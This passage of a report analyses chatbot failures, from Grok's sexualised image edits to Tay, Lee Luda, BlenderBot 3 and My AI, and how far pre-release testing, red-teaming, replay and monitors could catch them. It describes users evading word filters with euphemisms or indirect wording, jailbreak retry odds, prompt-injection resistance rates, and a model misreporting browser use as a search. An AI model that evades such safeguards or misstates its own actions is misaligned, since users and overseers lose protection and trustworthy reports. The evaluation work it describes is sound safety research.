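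None of this covers images that the researchers put in the wrong category. An AI tool did the sorting, which led Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* to advise some caution. The Center gives the tool's F1 score as 95%. F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged images that really are sexualised) with recall $R$ (the share of sexualised images that the tool flags):

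$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If precision and recall are both 95%, the false alarms and misses cancel out, and the estimate of three million needs no adjustment. The same F1 score could also come from a tool that finds every sexualised image but is wrong about nearly a tenth of the images it flags, in which case the true total would be about 2.7 million. If the tool raised no false alarms but missed nearly a tenth of the sexualised images, the total would be about 3.3 million. The range from 2.7 to 3.3 million is ten times as wide as the range from sampling error, and a larger sample would not narrow it.

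For the images of children, the Center added a manual check that the person was clearly under 18. This should have removed most false positives, but it couldn't recover images that the AI-assisted step had missed. A reviewer who must be sure will also leave out many older teenagers, so the count of 101 is more likely too low than too high.

Bouchaud found fewer, with 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire among 20,000. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, which probably reflects different dates and a narrower category. His often-quoted figure of 2% is a different measure that covers everyone who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing.

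### What the counts cannot show about consent

The three million images were not necessarily all violations. The Center didn't collect users' requests or the original pictures, so it can't separate edits of real photographs from images of people Grok generated from a written description, or tell whether an original was already sexualised. It also couldn't assess whether anyone had consented, and its report acknowledges these limits. Its definition is also broad enough to include the picture of himself in a bikini that Musk seemed happy to share.

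Some later accounts have dropped these qualifications. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes press reports of millions of "sexually explicit deepfakes of real and identifiable individuals". No count established that there were millions of such images, because a picture of someone in a bikini is not explicit in the usual sense and nobody checked how many of the people were real.

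There is still strong evidence that many of the people pictured were real and had not consented. Conger and colleagues saw users repeatedly ask Grok to undress women in photographs, and they quote a woman who demanded that one such picture of herself be deleted. Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed recognisable public figures, so most of the real people in it were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. No one has measured how many people were affected, but the number is certainly large.

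### A launch, not a malfunction

According to xAI, old instructions accidentally returned to Grok's prompt in July 2025, and removing them restored the bot the company had meant to run. The image-editing function released in December had no earlier, correct version to restore, because it was working as designed when it took a photograph and a request and published the result. Rolling it back meant withdrawing a product that Musk was promoting, in a week when X's head of product announced record engagement.

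The two incidents also call for different checks. A review of the prompt file would have missed the July fault, but in December anyone who approved the function could see that it accepted strangers' photographs and posted the results publicly. Ordinary users found the problem at once, without needing an attacker's skills.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that Grok's account posted on 2 or 3 January that "lapses in safeguards" had been found and were being fixed. A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its developer knew. X announced its restriction on undressing real people only on 14 January, although "lapses" suggests that a working guardrail had failed. At about that time, the share of images with people in minimal attire fell below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). A guardrail that cut the share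 that far within three weeks of launch could probably have been built before launch. Canada's privacy commissioner drew the same conclusion, saying that such measures belonged "at the outset", according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

X may have launched without that safeguard because it was in a hurry, or because it judged bikini edits to be harmless fun. Musk's own posts on 31 December fit the second explanation better, at least for pictures of adults who were in on the joke.

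## Were these failures foreseeable?

X and xAI could claim that nobody could have known what would happen, and their critics could reply that chatbots have publicly embarrassed their developers since at least 2016. Both sides may be right, because people use "foreseeable" for several kinds of knowledge.

### Three levels of foresight

A developer has *type foresight* when it knows that this kind of chatbot, deployed to this audience, is likely to fail in a certain way, such as by repeating hateful remarks. It has *update foresight* when it knows that a particular update introduces that failure, perhaps by adding an instruction to match the tone of a thread. *Output foresight* would mean predicting the specific reply, such as Grok naming Hitler when a user asked who could best deal with "this problem".

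According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), developers can predict how a model's average error will fall as they make it larger, but they can't predict what requests it will receive or how it will respond to a specific one.

The argument against hasty release needs only type foresight. Developers test an update to find out whether it carries a known type of failure, so not knowing the answer is no excuse for skipping the test. In rough terms, a test is worth running when

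$$p \cdot r \cdot L > C$$

where $p$ is the probability that the update carries the failure, $r$ the chance that the test catches it in time, $L$ the harm if it gets through, and $C$ the cost of the test, including the delay. Type foresight tells the developer that $p$ is too large to ignore, though it says nothing about $r$. Update foresight pushes $p$ towards 1, and at that point the developer has to decide whether to release the update at all.

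Accusing a company of choosing weak guardrails requires more evidence than accusing it of haste. The accuser has to show that someone with authority foresaw how an update could fail and went ahead with it anyway.

### From Tay to My AI

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in learning conversation from its users. The company had tested the bot. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) quotes Microsoft's public account, in which Peter Lee described filters, user studies and stress tests. Users still got Tay to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Some of the bad replies took little effort to get, such as an obscene one that a writer for MIT Technology Review received after teasing the bot about pop music. Lee blamed a coordinated attack but took "full responsibility for not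 seeing this possibility ahead of time".

The technology analyst Azeem Azhar thought Microsoft should have made Tay refuse to discuss words such as "genocide". Four years later Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, tried something similar with Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company told Kim and Chea (2021), in an interview in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that it had run a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people, picked biased and violent words out of their conversations, and banned the bot from using those words.

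Scatter Lab opened Luda to the public on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The bot attracted more than 750,000 users in 20 days, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021). Some used euphemisms to get around banned words, and Luda told people that it hated lesbians. Scatter Lab suspended the service in January. Critics also objected to how the company had collected private messages for training, so it then promised to discard the data and the trained models, according to The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021).

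The company later told Kim and Chea that its word list had been "insufficient", since it came from 2,000 people and 820,000 had talked to the bot. The arithmetic bears this out. If each user independently has a probability $q$ of hitting on a particular phrase that defeats the filter, the chance that at least one of $n$ users finds it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Suppose $q$, the chance that any one user finds the phrase, is one in 10,000. A pilot of 2,000 people would then have only an 18% chance of turning it up. Among 820,000 users, about 82 would find it, and they could tell the others. Before relaunching Luda, Scatter Lab added an abuse-detection model and penalties for abusive users, according to Asia Economy.

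Scatter Lab had also drawn a narrow lesson from Tay. In The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021), its chief executive denied that Luda was a second Tay, saying that Luda did not learn immediately from its users. That difference was real but did not prevent the same type of failure. Grok didn't retrain itself on hostile posts in July 2025 either, yet it copied their tone.

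Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 as a research demo on the web, open only to adults in the United States. Users had to accept that it might be offensive and promise not to provoke it. Fortune (2022) reported that within days the bot was repeating stereotypes about Jews and wealth. Meta kept the demo running. In an update to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Joelle Pineau, who ran the company's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies "painful" to see but defended public demos as necessary to build robust systems. Meta said the lesson was that researchers cannot simulate every conversation in advance, a point it had already made at launch.

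Pineau added that users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's replies as inappropriate, based on feedback covering 260,000 messages. At the 13,088 replies an hour that Mei and colleagues counted for Grok, the same rate would give about 14 inappropriate replies an hour. Users flag replies for many reasons, and the two bots differ greatly, but even a much lower rate would make some bad replies almost certain on any given day.

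Snap released My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT technology, in stages, starting with paying Snapchat subscribers on 27 February 2023. Snap's announcement, *Say Hi to My AI* (2023), warned that users could trick the bot "into saying just about anything" and added "sorry in advance!" A co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, then tested the bot while posing as a 13-year-old. It gave advice on setting the mood for first-time sex with a 31-year-old, according to Fast Company Middle East.

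Six weeks after the launch, Snap wrote that early conversations had helped it see which guardrails needed strengthening. Snap's *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* announced that the bot would now take account of the user's birthdate, and that Snap was adding OpenAI's moderation technology so that it could temporarily lock out people who misused the bot. Snapchat already held users' birthdates, so Snap could have thought of using them without six weeks of conversations. Snap opened My AI to all users on 19 April (Sternlicht, 2023, *Snapchat is making its ChatGPT-powered A.I. bot available to all users*).

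These cases are good evidence that this type of failure was foreseeable. They are much weaker evidence about the speed of updates, because all four companies were launching new bots rather than rushing out edits to existing ones, and each had taken some precautions. For updates to a bot already in use, the closest precedents for the July 2025 failure were xAI's own failures in February and May.

### What staff at X reportedly knew

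There is also evidence of what people inside the company knew about the image-editing function. In a February 2026 Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, possibly breaking the law. Users had also flagged requests to undress real women, including in a June 2025 post that drew more than 27 million views. Safety staff at X who wanted to raise concerns struggled to work out which xAI team to contact.

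Much of this rests on unnamed sources. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen people, including former employees of X and xAI and people familiar with Musk's thinking, some of whom spoke anonymously. The reporters cite "two of the people" for the warnings, and also cite two for the difficulty of finding the right team. One person who worked with Grok's image generator said that requests to undress someone had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that the bot complied about 90% of the time.

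The article doesn't quote or date the warnings. It describes them as being about what the tools "could" allow, which suggests that they came before the flood of images, but an outsider can't confirm this. The documents it describes in detail concern a waiver for staff who would handle explicit material and the instructions for xAI's companion chatbots. Former employees may also want to be remembered as having foreseen the trouble. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's requests for comment, so the companies have neither confirmed nor disputed its account.

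The June post, written at the time, shows that users were complaining in public about the failure six months before X put an editing button on every picture. Knobloch reports in *Sexualized deepfakes from Grok possibly calculated* that X spoke of "isolated cases" after the flood of images. That description is hard to reconcile with the June post or the later image counts.

If X's staff could not find the responsible team, the people who foresaw the problem may never have reached the people who could have prevented it. This might excuse an individual engineer at xAI, but it does little to excuse the companies, which decide whether staff have a channel for passing on such warnings.

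### Does hindsight make the failures look obvious?

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Companies can fairly complain about this, because staff and users at a large platform raise many alarms, most about harms that never happen, and after a disaster reporters look for the ones that came true. Nobody outside X knows what else its safety teams warned about in 2025, or how often they were wrong.

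One way to correct for this is to count only what people wrote or did before the failure. BlenderBot 3 and My AI pass easily, because Meta and Snap published their warnings at launch. With Luda, the chief executive's remark that he had expected abuse is worth little, since he made it after the abuse had begun, but Scatter Lab would not have compiled a list of banned words unless it expected trouble. Lee Jae-woong, who founded the internet company Daum, argued at the time that it should have filtered out discrimination from the start even if it had not anticipated misuse, according to Choi, in *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy*. (Iruda is another spelling of Lee Luda.)

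The case against Microsoft is weaker. In papers from 2008 and 2011, Miller and colleagues warned about software that changes as it learns from people. In the later paper, they wrote that they would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". These warnings came well before Tay, but they were so broad that they applied equally to learning software that never caused a scandal. Miller and colleagues also argue that Microsoft should have expected that Tay might behave in unanticipated ways. That is a good reason for general caution, but it doesn't help a developer decide which release to hold back.

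xAI knew before Grok's July failure that this type of failure was possible, because it had learned in May that one bad instruction could spoil replies in unrelated threads. But none of the published accounts suggests that anyone knew, before 7 July, that a code update was about to bring retired instructions back. Hindsight bias is therefore a serious objection to the claim that xAI could have foreseen the effect of that particular update.

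### The chatbots that caused no scandal

Microsoft had some reason to be optimistic about Tay after two years of mostly good experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it released in China in 2014. XiaoIce attracted millions of young users without a comparable scandal, and Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recalls that some coverage called it the "nicer" of the two. China's tighter control of online speech may have protected XiaoIce, and Microsoft could have given that difference more thought. CNN, reporting on BlenderBot 3, wrote of a "long history" of experimental bots getting into trouble soon after release, but such a history leaves out bots like XiaoIce that avoided it.

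Selection matters even more for the claim that haste causes failures. To test that claim, a researcher would compare the failure rates of hasty and careful releases:

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here $a$ is the number of hasty releases that failed and $b$ the number that did not, while $c$ and $d$ are the same counts for careful releases. The famous cases provide a few examples for $a$ and $c$, but almost none for $b$ and $d$. Every harmless edit to Grok's prompt belongs in $b$ or $d$, and xAI has not published a complete history of those edits. The precedents therefore can't show how much riskier a fast update is than a slow one.

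Some failures go uncounted too. *CAiRE* (2019) describes a research chatbot whose developers opened it to the public after a conference talk. More than 500 people used it in a week, and several reported unethical replies. If a user asked whether it would kill a human, the bot could answer that it wanted to. The developers retrained it on replies that users had corrected, and few people outside the field heard of it. Nobody knows whether uncounted failures or uncounted successes are more common.

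This objection doesn't defeat type foresight, which doesn't depend on a list of scandals. Meta and Snap both published failure rates calculated from good replies as well as bad ones. Snap found that 0.01% of My AI's replies contained language that broke its rules. That rate is very low, but Snap's *Early Insights on My AI* reports 10 billion conversations by 31 May 2023. If the rate held and each conversation contained just one reply, that would be a million bad replies. Most would have been minor, such as the bot repeating a user's rude word, so the figure is a better guide to how often a bot will break the rules than to how often it will cause serious harm.

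### When changes interact

Even a careful developer can fail to foresee that two individually harmless changes will combine badly, as the instructions that xAI blamed for the July flood may have done. An engineer who approved each line separately would not have been negligent in any ordinary sense. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* supports this defence by arguing that models' unpredictable behaviour makes the consequences of releasing them hard to anticipate.

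This argument is a good defence for not predicting the July flood, but it does little to excuse a failure to test. The less a developer can learn from examining the components separately, the more it needs to test the complete system before release. Meta reasoned similarly about BlenderBot 3. It expected surprises, so it limited the audience and warned people first.

Musk used a version of the surprise defence in January 2026. Siddiqui and colleagues quote him as saying that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes do "something unexpected", and that the company then fixes the bug at once. This may be true of some images of children, if users had to get around a working guardrail to make them. It does not explain most of the images, which came from ordinary requests to a function that was working as designed.

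### Which incidents were foreseeable, and at which level

No developer could have predicted the exact replies in any of these cases. The other two levels give different answers for different incidents.

| Incident | Type foresight | Update foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Yes, in general terms | Doubtful |
| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Yes | Partly, because Scatter Lab knew that users would try to provoke the bot |
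| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Yes | Yes, and Meta warned users |
| My AI, 2023 | Yes | Yes for trickery, and Snap could have foreseen the problem with children's ages |
| Grok's prompt, February 2025 | Yes | Yes for the employee who wrote the line, but not for the company |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Yes, after February | Partly for the person who made the edit |
| Grok's code, July 2025 | Yes, after May | Only for someone who read the full text reaching the model |
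| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Yes | Yes |

For the launches, foreseeing the update's failure means knowing that this particular bot had the flaw. In February, whoever told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump must have known what the instruction would do, but the company had no check through which anyone else would have found out before it went live. In May, the person behind the edit presumably wanted Grok to talk about South Africa in a certain way, but probably did not expect it to do so when users asked about baseball.

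The July failure is the best example of what critics of hasty updates have in mind. xAI had every reason to know that a faulty instruction could do great damage, but it apparently did not know that this update contained one.

The accusation that X rushed applies less well to the December launch. Users had been pointing out the danger since June, so X did not need a test to discover it, and the new button made the same misuse easier. If the Post's unnamed sources are right, X's own safety teams had also warned management, and the launch was a decision to accept a known risk.

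## What does testing before release catch, and what does it miss?

Testing before release could have helped most in July 2025, when xAI apparently did not know that its code update would bring back old instructions. Developers' five main ways to test an update are good at finding frequent or known failures, but much worse at finding rare failures and those that depend on a crowd of users.

### Five ways to test an update

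The blocking rules and times in this table are estimates based on ordinary software practice, because developers rarely publish their own.

| Method | What goes in | What the developer scores | What could block a release | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Prepared prompts | Share of replies that break a rule | A score below a fixed minimum, or clearly worse than the current version's | Minutes to hours |
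| Repeat tests | Prompts that caused earlier failures | Whether each failure returns | The return of any serious failure | Minutes |
| Human red-teaming | Attacks that people invent as they go | What went wrong, how badly and how easily | A severe failure with no fix | Days to weeks |
| Automated red-teaming | Attacks from another model | Share of attacks that succeed within a set number of tries | A success rate above a limit | Hours to days |
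| Replay | Past conversations, with a new final reply | Rate of each type of failure | A forecast rise in a serious type | Hours to days |

An offline evaluation runs the new version on prepared inputs before any user sees it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test on difficult conversations in which the company's existing models had given poor answers. The test measured the share of new replies that broke no content rule. On gore, that share fell from 80% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for the flagship GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI reported the drop and released the model, adding that users it believes to be under 18 get extra protection from gore. An evaluation can block a release only if someone has set a minimum score beforehand.

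A strict rule that automatically blocks release when a safety score falls can also delay a model because of a grading mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the score on hateful content fell from 94.3% to 86.8%. The company investigated and found that requests to translate forbidden text had caused the low score, although its policies allow such translations.

Tests also have to use the settings that users will get. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those account for the vast majority of use.

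A repeat test, or regression test, checks whether an old failure has come back. The developer keeps the prompt that caused the failure and runs it again on every new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes doing this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's guardrails. A few hundred such tests take minutes, so a developer can run them before releasing even a small prompt edit. But they catch only failures that have happened before. Tests based on Grok's May failure would have checked whether its replies to questions about baseball mentioned South Africa, and the July update would probably have passed. It is unclear why xAI had retired the instructions that came back in July. If it dropped them because of bad replies, rerunning the threads that produced those replies would have been the quickest way to catch the fault.

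Human red-teamers try to make the system fail and change tactics as they go, so they can find kinds of failure nobody anticipated. But it is harder to base a rule for blocking a release on their findings than on a score. OpenAI released its April 2025 GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A few dozen red-teamers working for a week also can't try everything that hundreds of thousands of users will try, as Scatter Lab learned after its pilot with 2,000 people.

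In automated red-teaming, a second model writes the attacks. It may send a prompt, read the reply, adjust its approach and try again, while a grader records whether any attempt worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work for many harmful requests. That is about 80 years of computing on one GPU, or three days on 10,000.

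Test results depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the attacker $n$ attempts and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Success rates per attempt look much better. When attackers planted instructions in outside text such as web pages, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 tries.

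### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a new version fails on a fraction $p$ of requests, and the developer tests it on $n$ requests drawn independently from the mix that users send. Each test passes with probability $1-p$, so the failure escapes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that could plausibly escape, set this to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

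When $n$ tests find no failures, statisticians use $3/n$ as a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate, because at any higher rate at least 95% of sets of $n$ tests would turn up a failure. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same figure for 100,000 samples, which have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies.

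The next table assumes a million replies a day, which is realistic for a bot like Grok. X users prompted Grok about a million times a day in the last week of August 2025, though it doesn't always answer. The last column shows how long the test replies would take at Grok's live pace of 13,088 replies an hour.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate | Time to generate the replies |
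|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2.3 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 23 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 9.5 days |

These are upper limits, and the true rate after a clean test may be far lower. The table still shows when skipping tests to save time is hard to defend. An update that spoils one reply in a thousand has a 95% chance of failing at least one of 3,000 tests, and running those tests would delay a prompt edit by perhaps half an hour, including automatic grading. Lowering the limit from a thousand failures a day to one takes a thousand times as much testing, and a developer facing that delay can reasonably argue for releasing the update and watching it closely instead.

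The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 prompts do not make 3,000 independent tests. If failures depend mainly on the topic, the whole set gives little more information than 100 independent tests, and the upper bound rises to about 3 in 100.

Graders also miss some failures. If a grader recognises only a fraction $g$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(gn)$. The monitor that OpenAI used to check GPT-5.5's coding work caught 69% of the cases on the borderline of its second-highest severity level. If a grader caught 69% of failures, the bound after 3,000 clean tests would be one failure in 690.

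### Why hostile users make the bound too optimistic

The biggest problem is the assumption that tests and live use have the same mix of requests. Let $h$ be the share of requests from users who are trying to make the bot fail, $p_1$ the failure rate on those requests, and $p_0$ the rate on all the others. The overall rate is

$$p = (1-h)\,p_0 + h\,p_1$$

In a hypothetical example, a bot fails on one ordinary request in a million and one hostile request in 50, and one test request in 1,000 is hostile. Its overall failure rate is then about 2 in 100,000, so 3,000 tests have a 94% chance of finding no failures. If the bot gets a million live requests a day with the same mix, it will fail about 21 times a day. Then one failure gets attention, other users copy the phrase that caused it, and hostile requests rise to 5% of the total. The bot now fails about 1,000 times a day, although nobody has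 changed it since the test.

In practice, $p_1$ rises too, because attackers drop the phrases that don't work and share the ones that do. They also retry attacks. An attack that works once in 100 tries will probably fail when a tester tries it once, but someone who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. On X, one success can be enough to embarrass the developer, because the attacker can take a screenshot.

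Adding more hostile prompts to a test helps find failures, but the failure rate then no longer estimates how often they will happen in ordinary use. A developer therefore needs both a representative sample and a deliberately hostile one, with a separate score for each.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Testing a single reply to a prompt gives little information, because the model can answer the same prompt differently next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 tries will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but it's still more worrying than one that produces it once in a billion.

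They then look at how the worst prompts get worse as the sample grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. For large $n$, they find roughly that

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants estimated from the ten worst prompts in the test. For example, suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. Ten times as many prompts has halved $-\log Q$, which is the same as taking the square root of the probability. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will fail about 10% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 32%. The developer can see trouble coming although every test prompt looked almost safe.

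To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, mostly by calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

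Some risks add up across many prompts that are each unlikely to cause harm. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, they will produce about ten harmful replies on average, and almost certainly at least one. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with smaller average errors than the simpler method.

In a second experiment, they generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities. They then forecast the highest probability that any of these prompts would make the model choose a power-seeking or similarly unwanted answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. This is encouraging for anyone worried about prompt edits, although answering a multiple-choice question is very different from arguing on X.

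The method does not solve the problem of hostile users. The test and live prompts came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users whose habits change. The method is also slow when the behaviour can take many forms, because the developer has to sample many replies to each prompt. With 100 replies to each of 1,000 threads, the test would take nearly eight hours at Grok's live pace, which is reasonable for a new model but long for a one-line edit.

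### Replaying past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tests a new model on conversations from its own traffic. Researchers draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about having used a tool. The share of bad replies in each category is the forecast of how often that misbehaviour will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers grade real conversations with it in the same way to see how accurate the forecast was.

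OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behavior's true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, the forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

OpenAI's older tests for system cards and launch decisions used sets of difficult prompts, selected because earlier models had failed on them. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with replay in 13 cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The difficult prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in seven cases, about as often as a coin toss would, while replay was right in 12. Difficult prompts can still show what a model does under pressure, but they seem to be a poor guide to whether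 ordinary users will see more failures after an update.

Replay did less well against the naive forecast that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average, largely because many rates had barely moved. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in eight. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

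To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rates had to come mainly from the test setup. Those differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

If xAI had tested for Grok's July failure by sending threads straight to the model with the published prompt, the test would have left out the eleven old instructions and found nothing wrong. Replaying the threads through the code that handles live requests would have included those instructions. The July update needed a test of the whole system, like the one xAI describes for new models.

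Small updates may also deserve more testing than they get. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than they changed when OpenAI replaced it with the next. Edits to the system prompt and changes in what people asked may each explain part of this. A developer who runs these tests only on new models would miss such shifts.

Later results are mixed. In April 2026, OpenAI called the procedure "still experimental" and acknowledged that some estimates had large biases. By July, when it replayed GPT-5.5's traffic through GPT-5.5, the typical error had fallen to a factor of 1.2. This replay measures how well the test imitates the live system, but a forecast can still be wrong if users change their behaviour. OpenAI also could not check its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, because it had changed the procedure since making them. The GPT-5.4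 forecasts therefore remain the best test of the method. The researchers finalised them before looking at the outcomes, but used a procedure that OpenAI had revised after GPT-5.4's release.

The July replay also predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies with the new model. OpenAI judged that the rate was still low enough and went ahead with the release. At a million replies a day, the increase would mean about 200 more such replies, before any filter removed them.

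According to OpenAI, replay can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At a million replies a day, a failure at that rate would still happen about five times a day. Replay can also miss problems with a new function that nobody has used yet. That would be a weak excuse for missing the problems with Grok's image editing, because users had been asking the bot to undress women for months before the December launch, and a sample of their threads would have contained such requests. But the developer would have had to keep the pictures in the sample. OpenAI leaves out conversations with file attachments, so an exact copy of its procedure would have excluded those requests.

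Outsiders can do something similar with public data. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024, and got weaker but still useful forecasts for newer models. X threads are public, so researchers could replay them through Grok's API, though without any instructions that xAI adds only on X.

### Why private-chat tests miss failures in public threads

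Most of these methods were designed for a conversation between one user and one chatbot. A private-chat test usually varies the user's request and leaves the thread context empty or fills it with the same user's earlier messages. A bot that answers isolated questions well can therefore pass the test but behave badly when it replies in a thread where strangers have posted hateful remarks.

A polite test prompt would not have exposed the problem with the tone-matching instruction that xAI blamed in July 2025. Testers would have had to try each request in several kinds of thread, including hostile ones. For instance, trying 100 requests in 20 different threads would take 2,000 tests, enough to show whether the chatbot's response to the same request becomes dangerous in a hostile thread.

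Tests of single replies also leave out the bot's own earlier replies in the thread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok writes a hateful reply one time in 1,000 in a clean thread, but one time in five once it has written one in that thread. Based on such tests, we would expect 0.05 hateful replies in a thread where Grok answers 50 times. The true average would be about 0.29, nearly six times as many. Threads this long are uncommon, but they tend to be popular.

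Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments when they simulated more than one turn of a ChatGPT conversation. That result may not hold on X, where several people react to a reply, imitate each other and bring in new users. A developer could test this by having a few simulated users with different aims take turns in the same thread with the bot, then grading the whole thread.

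Graders also need information about who is affected. "Put me in a bikini" under a user's own photo and "put her in a bikini" under a stranger's photo can lead to nearly identical pictures. A grader can't distinguish the two cases from the finished picture alone, or from the request without checking who posted the photo.

### What outsiders found in Grok

The clearest independent evidence from 2026 is *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. It tested Grok from November 2025 to January 2026 with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. Its testers used the mobile app, the website and the @grok account on X, and avoided sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers would not know.

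They found failures in all three places. In the app's Kids Mode, Grok told a 14-year-old's account a joke mocking obese people. On X, it gave another 14-year-old's account specific guidance on violence. The app's companion for teenagers, a cartoon red panda, drifted into sexual role-play in long conversations, which a test of its first few replies would have missed.

The testers found that @grok, the X account, had looser guardrails than the app, repeated stereotypes more often, and tolerated more abuse and conspiracy theories. A developer that tested only the app would therefore have overestimated the safety of the public bot, which can embarrass or harm third parties in front of an audience.

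Common Sense Media also tested X's restriction on undressing real people on 15 January, the day after X announced it. Testers using a free account could still get revealing fake images fairly easily. One way was to word the request less directly. xAI could have tried that before releasing the fix, and automated red-teaming is well suited to producing hundreds of rewordings of a forbidden request.

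The assessment doesn't report how many attempts succeeded or failed, so it doesn't show how common these failures were. By January, the testers also knew from the news where to look. But the assessment does show that a small group of outsiders could find serious problems without special access or much technical skill. xAI could have done the same before launch, with the advantage of seeing the full prompt.

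Two 2026 tests described earlier support repeating such checks after each update. Finding a change in the study of abortion conversations took a careful comparison between versions, but any repeat test based on the January scandal should have caught the banned content that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September.

### Does red-teaming reduce incidents after release?

There is little direct evidence that red-teaming before release reduces incidents afterward. A good study would need records of many updates, some with red-teaming and some without, and a count of the incidents that followed each. Even then, a simple comparison could mislead, because developers tend to test their riskiest releases hardest. Red-teamed updates could therefore have more incidents even if the testing prevented some.

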